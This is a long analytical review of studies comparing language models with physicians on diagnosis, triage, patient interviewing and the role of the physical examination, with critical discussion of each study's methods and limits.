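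This check is weaker than it sounds because it rests on few cases. The percentages imply 109 older cases and 34 newer ones. By a rough calculation, with numbers this small, the model could be anywhere from 10 points better to more than 20 points worse on unseen cases. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, concludes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that memorization is unlikely, but that only a prospective study, which follows new patients, could rule it out.

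The six diagnostic cases in the table are better evidence on this point, because their owners have kept them private so that nobody can memorize the answers. o1-preview scored 97% on them. Buckley and colleagues also found similar performance on newer conferences. Memory may have helped a little with the published cases, but it cannot easily explain the whole result, and it is even less likely to explain the result of the sixth experiment, which used private hospital records.

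### Seventy-six emergency patients

For that experiment, the researchers picked patients at random from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, all of whom had gone on to a general medical ward or intensive care. The final analysis covers 76 patients. A preprint, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reports slightly different percentages for 79 patients and describes the methods more fully. The version published in *Science* dropped the word "superhuman".

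The researchers gave the model each patient's record as it stood at three points. At triage, a nurse had recorded the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, means of arrival and urgency level, along with a short note and a presumptive diagnosis. After an emergency physician had seen the patient, the record also contained the history, examination, laboratory results, scan reports and the physician's account of the decisions. At admission, it also contained the notes of the ward or intensive care team, including their assessment and plan.

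Two attending internists read the same records and wrote their own lists. Two other internists had already reviewed each patient's full record, including later visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. These two then graded the lists on the Bond score without knowing who or what had written them. To hide the source, the researchers cut every list to five diagnoses and had a separate language model spell out abbreviations and standardize the format. Asked about the source, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. A score of 4 or 5, for an exact or very close diagnosis, counted as a success.

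| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model succeeded with 51 patients and the physicians with 42 and 38. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points. The model and both physicians improved as the record grew, but the physicians caught up somewhat, and by admission the model was only two patients ahead of the better physician.

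This is by far the strongest of the six experiments. The physicians and the model worked on the same patients with the same information, and the cap of five diagnoses removed most of the advantage of writing long lists. Adam Rodman, a senior author and one of the two graders, told Narang (2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*) that the model's diagnostic performance "holds with real clinical data" and is not just an artefact of vignettes. That seems right to me for the triage row, though not for every row.

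Two physicians are a small sample. They differed from each other by four patients at triage and by seven at each of the two later points, while the model beat the better of them by nine patients at triage, eight at the second point and two at admission. A third or fourth physician might have narrowed the gap or widened it. Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, points out in You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage* that neither was an emergency physician. Both were internists, who rarely work from a triage note, and they did best relative to the model at admission, the stage they know. Headlines saying that AI had beaten emergency doctors were therefore wrong, and NPR corrected its own.

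The averages also don't show which patients' cases the model got wrong. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that errors might cluster among elderly patients, people who speak little English or those with unusual symptoms. The study has no analysis of this. According to Michigan Public, Rodman doubts that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

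### Twenty-one models and the list of possibilities

The less favourable study came from Mass General Brigham, another Boston hospital group. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case moved from differential diagnosis to tests, final diagnosis and then management. The models had to select every correct option for each question, and medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

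Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information, but their failure rates on differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues had seen the same pattern in an earlier study, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, in which ChatGPT was most accurate on the final diagnosis, at 76.9%, and least accurate on the initial differential. They conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open.

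Rao's scoring was far stricter than the Bond score. An answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question offers ten conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right 0.85¹⁰ of the time, or about 20%, and so fails about 80% of such questions. If a patient has pneumonia and a model lists pneumonia, a lung clot and heart failure, but the answer key also includes asthma, Brodeur's graders would have given the list full marks, while Rao's would have failed it.

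Other figures in the study are much more favorable to the models. Their overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%. In a regression, accuracy on differential diagnosis was about 21 percentage points below accuracy on final diagnosis. That is a real weakness, but it is much smaller than the gap between failing 80% of questions and failing fewer than 10%. The study's headline measure, PrIME-LLM, also makes scores look low. It plots accuracy in five categories as the corners of a pentagon and divides the pentagon's area by the largest possible area. Because area grows with the square of length, a model with 88% accuracy in every category would score only about 0.78, the top score in the study.

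The test conditions also differed. Rao and colleagues switched off optional reasoning settings and web search to compare basic models, whereas o1 always reasons at length. They also asked for the differential at the start of the case, when the least information was available. On the hospital conferences, Buckley and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 listed the right diagnosis in only 27% of cases after the first piece of information. That share rose by 28 percentage points by the fifth.

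Physicians did not take the same test, so it is unclear whether an 80% failure rate is bad. Experienced doctors might well disagree with the manual about which conditions belong on a list. The failure rate also counts both omitting a dangerous condition and including a harmless extra one as failures, so it does not by itself show that models settle on a diagnosis too early. The two studies are compatible if models usually name the right disease but are less reliable at listing all the conditions a careful physician would want to exclude.

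### What the record already contained

A medical record is partly a product of clinical reasoning. Someone decided that the patient's trip abroad was worth writing down and ordered the scan whose result the model reads. By the second point in the emergency experiment, the record included the physician's thinking, and by admission it included a team's written assessment. Some of the model's 81.6% score at admission must come from reading other people's conclusions.

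Buckley and colleagues gave Dr. CaBot, a system they had built on GPT-5.4, the referral letters of 72 patients with undiagnosed diseases. It named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases, or 64%. In a subset of 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis, it was correct in eight, or 31%, about half the overall rate. That is still impressive for patients whose own doctors had not been able to diagnose them.

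The usual reply is that the physicians in the Boston experiment read the same notes, so the notes cannot explain why the model beat them. This supports the comparison but not the absolute figures. Some evidence also suggests that the careful selection of details matters less than feared. When Buckley and colleagues removed the normal findings that a physician has to look for, such as the absence of swollen glands, the share of cases with the right diagnosis ranked first fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

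Errors in the record may be more of a problem than gaps. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which researchers planted an invented laboratory value, sign or disease in the prompt. Models accepted the invention and built on it in 50% to 82% of cases. The paper also describes the triage information in the Boston study as physicians' documentation, but according to the preprint a nurse recorded it. The model therefore did well from a short note that no physician had written, which is mildly encouraging for the idea of less-trained staff working with a model. Still, a triage nurse is a trained observer, and a medical assistant's note might be much worse.

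The experiment also put the physicians at a disadvantage because they had to work from text alone, without seeing whether the patient was grey and sweating or hearing hesitation in an answer. They would presumably have done better at the bedside. But a physician who supervises from another room also works mostly from notes, so the comparison is reasonably fair for that role.

### Naming the disease and spotting the danger

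Panthagani's main complaint is that emergency doctors are trying to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them, not to guess the final diagnosis. They deliberately fill their lists with such conditions even when heartburn is more likely, and they lose points for this under the Boston scoring.

A doctor who is right more often can still be less safe. In a hypothetical group of 100 people with chest pain, four are having a heart attack. One doctor correctly diagnoses 90 of the 96 milder cases but misses two of the heart attacks, and is right 92% of the time. A more suspicious doctor correctly diagnoses only 70 of the milder cases but catches all four heart attacks, and is right 74% of the time. Most patients would be wise to choose the second doctor, up to the point where needless tests start to cause harm.

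Brodeur and colleagues accept much of this. They write that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate treatment and disposition (where the patient goes next), and they call their experiment a proof of concept. Every patient in it was ill enough to be admitted, so it could not test whether a model would send home someone who needed admission. Their closest measure of danger was the cannot-miss result, where the model had no clear advantage or disadvantage. With 18 responses from the model, that comparison could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

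### Newer models

The models in both April studies date from 2024 and 2025. By September 2026 researchers had tested several later models, which did better on diagnosis than on the rest of the reasoning.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, the study of Doctorina, also tested four general models and eight Polish physicians on 150 invented primary care patients, whom they had to question in writing. The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 57.0% of cases, compared with 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70.7% for GPT-5.6-sol, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 78.7% for Kimi K3. When other diagnoses on the case's reference list also counted, the physicians scored 85.0%, higher than Gemini and GPT. Reviewers rated the physicians' treatment plans poor or very poor in 26.3% of cases, compared with 5.3% for Claude Opus 5. The exact margins are somewhat suspect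 because Doctorina's maker ran the study and reviewers graded the general models in a separate batch from the physicians.

In that study, getting the diagnosis right correlated only weakly with getting the treatment right, with coefficients between 0.09 and 0.29 in all six groups, human and machine. Some treatment plans cover several possible diseases, so a plan can be sensible even when the diagnosis is wrong. A correct diagnosis can also come with a poor plan. High diagnostic scores are therefore weak evidence of skill in choosing treatment.

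The weakness that Rao and colleagues found also appears in harder cases. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 complicated blood cancer cases in three rounds, and the models had to request the information they wanted. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall. All 32 models were weakest at weighing alternative diagnoses, averaging 43.6%, against 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. The scoring gave partial credit, so Rao's all-or-nothing rule cannot be the only reason that models score poorly on differential diagnoses. No physicians took this test either.

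Many of the models also stuck with their first mistakes. A first-round diagnosis that was wrong or incomplete became fully correct by the third round only 34.4% of the time. The strongest models corrected themselves much more often. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B, one of the weaker models, corrected one of 14. Braitsch and colleagues used a version of the R-IDEA scale too, and 91% of the models' written reasoning reached the threshold for high quality, even though many of the conclusions were wrong. This makes o1-preview's 78 perfect scores somewhat less impressive, because a model can explain its reasoning well and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

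Two other tests suggest that models are least dependable on the items that matter most. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, had clinicians write five deliberately difficult cases and weight each point of a good answer by its importance. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 80–90% of the minor criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones. Five cases are very few, and critical points may simply be harder. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) covered 1,100 consultation tasks, 20 language models and four clinical tools. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a necessary test. A less-trained worker is unlikely to notice such an omission, even if they might question a strange drug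 recommendation.

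## Getting the facts from the patient

In nearly all the tests so far, somebody had gathered the facts before the model saw the case. In a clinic, the facts have to come from the patient, and getting them takes a skill doctors call elicitation. It means knowing what to ask, noticing what the patient has left out, and judging what an answer means. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites older estimates that the patient's history alone provides the basis for 75–80% of diagnoses.

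Suppose a 29-year-old woman tells a clinic worker that she has had pain low on her right side since the morning. Appendicitis is one of the first diagnoses to consider. The worker asks whether she could be pregnant, and she says no, she had a period last week. When the worker asks whether it was normal, she says it was ten days late and very light. The most urgent possibility is now an ectopic pregnancy, one growing outside the womb, because women can mistake the bleeding it causes for a period. She could bleed to death if it ruptures, and a urine pregnancy test would take a few minutes. Her first answer was honest, but a less careful worker would have stopped there and written down "not pregnant".

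As with the man's missed heart murmur, a model given only "pain low on the right, not pregnant" could reason well and still miss what is wrong with the patient. Sivanathan and colleagues suggest that models may not notice the gap because learning to predict text does not require noticing what the text lacks, and because later training to be helpful may favour answering straight away. The explanation is plausible, but the failure can't be a fixed limit, because models ask sensible questions when instructed to.

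### People with a chatbot and people without one

Many people already describe their symptoms to a chatbot on their own. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, cites a poll in which 41% of Americans who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two of ten invented scenarios. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions worth considering. Participants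 chose a step on the scale and named the conditions that led them to choose it. Their answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one on the doctors' list.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The fourth group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

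| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | a little under half | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one. Bean and colleagues report that the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group, and the control figure in the table is estimated from those odds. The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The four groups did not differ significantly in identifying the right level of care. Overall, 43% of those answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

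The two columns show different problems. Adding a person lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points on naming the condition, but by only about 13 on choosing the level of care, because the models alone averaged only 56.3% on that question. Even a perfect conversation with these models would have sent many people to the wrong place. Some of the 60-point gap may also come from scoring that again favours long lists, since participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

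### Where the information was lost

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions, starting with what people told the model. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in just seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the problem, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

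The models also misinterpreted what people told them. In two conversations, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, which in one case was "Saudi Arabia". In two others, the model first gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the person gave more detail.

In the worst example, two people described the scenario of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. According to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), the model told one of them that it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested rest in a dark room. The other had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, and the model told that person to go to the emergency room. Bean said that "very small words make very big differences". A doctor would not rely on the patient's choice of words, because whether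 a severe headache began suddenly is one of the first things to ask. The model's reply about migraine contained no questions.

More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The replies included a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but under 34.5% of the final answers did. Participants would have comfortably beaten the control group if they had copied down every condition the model mentioned. The replies contained 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so their selection was hardly better than picking at random. One participant relied on the model because it "seemed pretty confident". Another was more careful, holding back a detail to check the model's suggestions against later.

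Getting the facts from the patient is therefore only part of the problem. A patient who has told the model everything still has to decide which of its suggestions to believe, and that takes some of the medical knowledge the patient was hoping to get from the model.

### Newer models and real symptoms

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, and all three models are long out of date. Newer models have more medical knowledge. But the old ones already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the facts, so more knowledge could not have closed much of that gap. A newer model would have to be better at the conversation, asking more questions and making clear which of its suggestions matters most. Models may well have improved at this since 2024, but medical exam scores would not show it. On licensing exam questions about the same ten conditions,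 the models sometimes scored above 80% where the people using them scored below 20%.

Simulated patients are no substitute for a new trial with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, relevant conditions appeared in 60.7% of answers, far more than the participants managed. Simulated patients and real people also had difficulty with different scenarios.

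No repeat of the trial with newer models and human participants seems to have appeared by late 2026. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared DeepSeek with a search engine on 48 short vignettes, with 6,360 adults taking part. It is complete, but its registration gives no results. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tests models chosen to resemble current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It checks whether they ask the key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plans, with and without a short guiding instruction. This covers the model's side of the conversation, but in the Oxford trial at least as much was lost on the participants' side.

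The other obvious objection is that nobody in the Oxford trial was ill. Participants earned £2.25 and were not in pain, so they may have tried less hard than a frightened person would. They also could not answer questions that the scenario did not cover. In other ways their task was easier than a patient's, because the scenario listed every important symptom, though mixed with irrelevant details. The woman with the late period had no such text. It is hard to say which of these differences is larger, and studying people with symptoms of their own would be a better test.

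### When the model asks the questions

In a study run through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026, Breda and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version behaved much like an ordinary chatbot and left users to decide what to mention. Two went through the standard questions of a medical history, such as where the problem is, when it began, how bad it is, and what makes it better or worse. The last two chose their own questions. Each version then listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the top five included the diagnosis the person reported getting from a health professional.

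The four versions that led the interview were on average about 28% more accurate than the ordinary one. This suggests that people can supply much of the information a model needs by answering its questions. The versions with standard questions found the reported diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and those that generated their own questions found it 72.1% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is encouraging for less-trained staff, who can read standard questions from a card.

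The study has several weaknesses. Only 1,228 people, fewer than one in ten, reported a diagnosis, and the researchers had to rely on those reports. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the model, but they could not ask their own questions. The biggest limitation for comparison with Oxford is that the study scored the model's list of diagnoses and did not test whether people drew the right conclusion from it, the step where the Oxford participants lost the most accuracy.

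### AMIE with actors and with patients

Google has also built a system that conducts a whole consultation, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, or AMIE. Its early trials used trained actors as patients, as medical schools do in examinations. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these trials as showing that AMIE's diagnostic reasoning was comparable to that of primary care doctors and in some respects better. In a later trial with actors, published in *Nature* in 2026, specialists compared how AMIE and 21 primary care doctors managed disease. Google reports that AMIE matched the doctors overall and that its plans were more precise and followed guidelines more closely.

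Typing may have put the doctors at a disadvantage in such trials. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) includes a pilot in which AMIE and primary care doctors interviewed actors by text, voice or video, and an automated system scored their history-taking. By text, AMIE scored 78.3% and the doctors 57.5%. By voice, AMIE's score stayed the same and the doctors' rose to 77.5%. By video, AMIE scored 81.7% and the doctors 72.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. On these figures, AMIE leads in typed interviews mostly because doctors take a poorer history when they have to type.

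Actors playing patients know what is supposed to be wrong with them and have learned how to present it. In the first test of AMIE with real patients, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, had 100 patients chat with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The test ran from April to November 2025 at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care practice in Boston.

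The system leads the interview in stages. It first asks for the main complaint, and then chooses each question according to which diagnoses it is considering and what it still doesn't know. Throughout, it keeps a running summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis and a list of missing information. Before giving any opinion, it repeats its understanding to the patient and invites corrections. Then it presents possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor and answers questions. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit. (In another version, tested with actors, AMIE only takes the history and sends its advice to a physician for approval.)

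A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if a patient seemed at risk or distressed, but never needed to. The physician did interject three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Two patients then missed their appointments, which left 98 for analysis. Eight weeks after the visit, three internists determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases, among its top three in 75%, and first in 56%. Other physicians, who did not know which work was AMIE's, rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the patients' own clinicians, though the clinicians' plans were more practical and better value for money.

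These are good results for a first trial, but the comparison is confounded. The clinicians had AMIE's transcript, and although they didn't always read it, its suggestions may have influenced their diagnoses. No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, so AMIE may have been scored partly against diagnoses it had influenced. The clinicians also had the advantage of seeing the patient.

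The physicians who reviewed the transcripts rated AMIE's history-taking favourably in nearly every case. The few poor ratings were for missing details about past illnesses, family history and medication. The supervising physicians said it could bring a rambling account back to the important details. The patients' clinicians compared its summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, who has more training than most medical assistants. More worryingly, AMIE grew more certain over the course of a conversation to a similar degree whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong, so a health worker could not rely on its confidence to tell when something was missing.

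The patients were also easier to interview than many. The clinic's staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints, and anyone who could not use a laptop or desktop computer. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, and the supervisors found that older people took longer because they typed slowly and had more to report. Two people had given clinic staff other reasons for their appointments, but the chat revealed that one really wanted to discuss a pregnancy and the other a mental health problem, so both had to leave the study partway through.

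The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off. Google and the telehealth company Included Health have since launched a randomized study across the United States, described in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. They have not yet published results.

### Whether someone in between would help

A person with some training might tell the model more than lay people do and choose better among its suggestions. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, gives this idea some support. Students with a model chose the right top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for students without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of those with a model were right and none of those without one were. The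 Oxford participants also had a full written case but gained nothing from using a model. Training may well explain the difference, because students know which details to pass on and can tell a sensible suggestion from a silly one. But the cases and the measures also differed, and the students did not have to question a patient.

A larger trial with real patients suggests the opposite. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 people at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot called PreA on their own, to use it with support from staff, or to go straight to the specialist. PreA interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own, 3.17 for those who had staff support, and 4.41 for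 those who didn't use it. Staff support made no measurable difference to consultation length or to the ratings patients and specialists gave, even though 15% of the participants had no more than a primary school education.

This is weaker evidence against the need for an intermediary than it first appears. Shorter visits and better ratings do not show that PreA had the right facts, and the specialists who saw these patients could ask for whatever was missing. The support from staff may also not have included clinical help with the answers. In the proposal to pair less-trained staff with models, no specialist is available to fill the gaps, so the worker and the model have to get the history right.

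The premise that language models apply knowledge to the case therefore holds much better when the model has the facts than when a patient uses a chatbot alone. Choosing the questions is probably the easiest part to hand over, because a model can do it and a fixed list did just as well in the Fitbit study. An intermediary would be more useful after the answer comes back, when someone has to question whether last week's bleeding was a period, or decide which of the model's two or three suggestions would call for an ambulance. The Oxford participants were poor at that last decision, and trials of models that interview patients have mostly left it to doctors.

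## What a physical examination adds

Even a good interview cannot reveal facts the patient does not know, such as a heart murmur, which someone has to find by listening to the heart. If older estimates are right that the history alone is enough for 75–80% of diagnoses, such findings decide few cases, and it matters less who does the examination.

### Where the 80% comes from

*A is for aphorism*, an article in an Australian journal for family doctors, traces the figure to a study of British outpatients. In that study, *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975) asked hospital physicians to write down a diagnosis after reading the family doctor's letter and taking the history, and again after examining the patient. Two months later the researchers compared these diagnoses with the final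 one. The diagnosis made after the letter and history was already right for 66 of 80 new patients (82.5%). The examination helped make the diagnosis in seven patients, and laboratory tests in another seven. Examination helped most with diseases of the heart and blood vessels. For example, one patient who seemed to have heart failure from high blood pressure turned out to have a narrowed aortic valve.

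Peterson and colleagues found almost identical shares in 1992, according to the German review *Medical history taking and clinical examination in emergency and intensive care medicine* (2020). An Indian study of 98 patients, *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), attributed 78.6% of diagnoses to the history, 8.2% to the examination and 13.3% to tests.

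These figures probably understate what examination contributes. Hampton and colleagues left out 40 patients whose family doctors had diagnosed high blood pressure, because a physical sign had settled the diagnosis before they arrived. Including those patients would raise the examination's share from 9% to 39% and lower the history's to 55%. Some referral letters also mentioned a murmur or a lump, so part of what the researchers counted as history came from an earlier examination. The history also came first, so it was credited with any diagnosis that either method could have made. The study included no emergency patients, and the researchers warned against applying their results elsewhere.

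Studies of sicker patients give mixed results. HealthExec's *AIM* describes an Israeli study of 442 adults admitted through an emergency department. About 20% of the correct diagnoses came from the history alone, another 40% from the history and examination together, and 33% from the history plus basic tests, with or without an examination. But *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites a study of 243 patients with chest symptoms in which 41% were correctly diagnosed after the history, and the examination did not raise that share.

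Counting only the final diagnoses that examinations provide may also miss much of their value. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter*, a 1988 study, found that examination and urgent laboratory tests did little to suggest the correct diagnosis but more to eliminate the alternatives. A doctor who feels a soft abdomen and stops worrying about a burst appendix has learned something useful, even if the examination doesn't reveal that the patient has gastroenteritis.

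### Taking the examination away

In *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, Fukuzawa, Yanagita and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 only the patient histories from 30 vignettes, and it diagnosed 23 correctly. When they added the examination findings and test results, it diagnosed 28 correctly. From the history alone, it mistook appendicitis for gastroenteritis and a middle ear infection for a cold. Because the researchers added the examination findings and test results together, the study cannot show which helped more.

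Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, removed one kind of information at a time from exam questions. On questions from the US licensing exam, models lost the most accuracy without physical examination findings or test results. On a harder set, they lost the most without the patient's history. Exam writers decide where to put the clues, so these rankings are a poor guide to what matters in a clinic.

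Video visits are a more realistic test, because the doctor can see and question the patient but not touch them. *Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine* covered 2,393 Mayo Clinic patients who had a video visit in 2020 and then saw a clinician in the same specialty in person for the same problem. The diagnoses matched in 86.9% of cases. *Diagnostic Concordance of Telemedicine as Compared With Face-to-Face Care* found 74% agreement among 104 patients at rural Indian clinics, and *Feasibility, Diagnostic Accuracy, and Satisfaction of an Acute Pediatric Video Interconsultation Model* found 78.2% among 165 children in Catalonia.

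About one in eight to one in four diagnoses changed when the patient came in person. Lack of touch cannot explain all of these changes, since two doctors who both see a patient in person sometimes disagree. The Mayo figure also covers only people who had a second visit, and they may have been harder to diagnose than those who didn't need one.

### What one finding is worth

The value of a finding depends on how much it changes the probability of a disease. The physician who combined the headache patient's age, jaw pain and loss of sight multiplied the odds of disease by a likelihood ratio for each. The likelihood ratio is the share of people with the disease who have the finding, divided by the share of people without the disease who have it.

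Suppose 200 people come to a clinic with cough and fever, and 40 of them (20%) have pneumonia. A hypothetical chest sign is present in 30 of those 40 (75%) and in 24 of the other 160 (15%), so its likelihood ratio is 75/15, or 5. Of the 54 people with the sign, 30 have pneumonia, so finding it raises the probability of pneumonia from 20% to about 56%. Using odds gives the same answer. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 5 gives odds of 1.25, which is a probability of 1.25/2.25, or about 56%.

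The absence of a sign also has a likelihood ratio. Here 25% of people with pneumonia lack the sign, compared with 85% of the others, which gives a ratio of about 0.3. Of the 146 people without the sign, 10 have pneumonia, or about 7%. A ratio close to 1 means that the finding hardly changes the probability of disease.

The next table gives published ratios for real signs, taken from the textbook chapter *The Value of the Physical Examination in Modern Medicine* (Verghese and McGee, 2025) and from *The Evidence-Based Physical Examination as a Patient Safety Practice* (McGee, 2012). The percentages show a patient's probability of disease after each result, starting from 20%.

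| Sign | Condition in question | If present | If absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck veins stay swollen while the examiner presses on the abdomen | Raised pressure in the left heart | 8.0 (67%) | 0.3 (7%) |
| Crackles in the lungs | Raised pressure in the left heart | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Crackles in the lungs | Pneumonia | 2.8 (41%) | 0.8 (17%) |
| Any of three abnormal eye movement signs | Stroke, in a patient with sudden dizziness | 17.2 (81%) | 0.01 (under 1%) |

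Crackles help somewhat in diagnosing pneumonia but not the heart condition, and a worker who hears them can learn this from a model. A model could help even more with the eye signs, one of which is easy to misread. The examiner turns the patient's head quickly and watches whether the eyes stay on target. In an inner ear disorder, they slip off and then jump back. If they stay on target, the test is called "normal", but in a dizzy patient that result points towards a stroke. A worker might well find it reassuring, and a model could correct that mistake if the worker had turned the head fast enough for the result to be valid.

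### Examinations that nobody did

Hospitals struggle to count missed findings because nobody records what they failed to notice. In *Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors*, Verghese, Charlton and colleagues (2015) instead collected 208 physicians' accounts of errors caused by inadequate examinations. In 63% of the accounts, nobody had done the relevant examination. In 14%, the doctor found the sign but misinterpreted it, and in 11%, the doctor missed the sign or did not look for it.

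The consequences included a missed or late diagnosis in 76% of cases, late treatment or none in 42%, and unnecessary treatment in 18%. Most often two physicians had missed the same finding, and 66 of the oversights took more than five days to discover. Many of the findings were not subtle. Stanford Medicine 25's *Medical Errors and Adverse Events from a Missed or Inadequate Physical Exam* (2016) reproduces the full list, which includes a gunshot wound in an emergency room, several strangulated hernias, and a twin pregnancy that doctors overlooked before removing the woman's womb.

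The stories don't measure how common such errors are. According to Stanford Health Care's *The Importance of the Physical Exam*, the surveys went to 5,000 physicians, and those who replied presumably chose cases they remembered well. Doctors are also more likely to learn about a skipped examination than about a faint murmur that nobody heard, so the 63% may overstate how many of these errors come from skipped examinations. Still, the stories suggest that a reminder to examine the patient could prevent many mistakes, and a model that reads the notes could give that reminder.

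A language model could use physical examination findings from a patient's notes only if the doctor recorded them honestly. Verghese and McGee describe charts that implied a complete examination when the doctor had done a hasty one or none, and they point out that templates and copied text in electronic records make this easy. If the words "abdomen soft, no masses" came from a template, a model reading them has no way to detect that.

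### When examiners disagree

Two clinicians who examine the same patient often report different findings. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Verghese and McGee give values from 0.08 to 0.71 in different studies for judging whether the neck veins are swollen. The value is 0.92 for the test in the table that involves pressing on the abdomen, so a precise method seems to improve agreement a great deal.

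Experts who read scans disagree too. Kappa is only 0.38 to 0.58 for whether a chest X-ray shows the kind of shadow that pneumonia causes. McGee argues from such figures that physical examination is as reliable as the technology that doctors trust more. That may be a fair comparison of single readings, but a second radiologist can look at the same X-ray the next day. A supervising physician who doubts a report of "no murmur" has to listen to the patient's heart or send someone else to do it.

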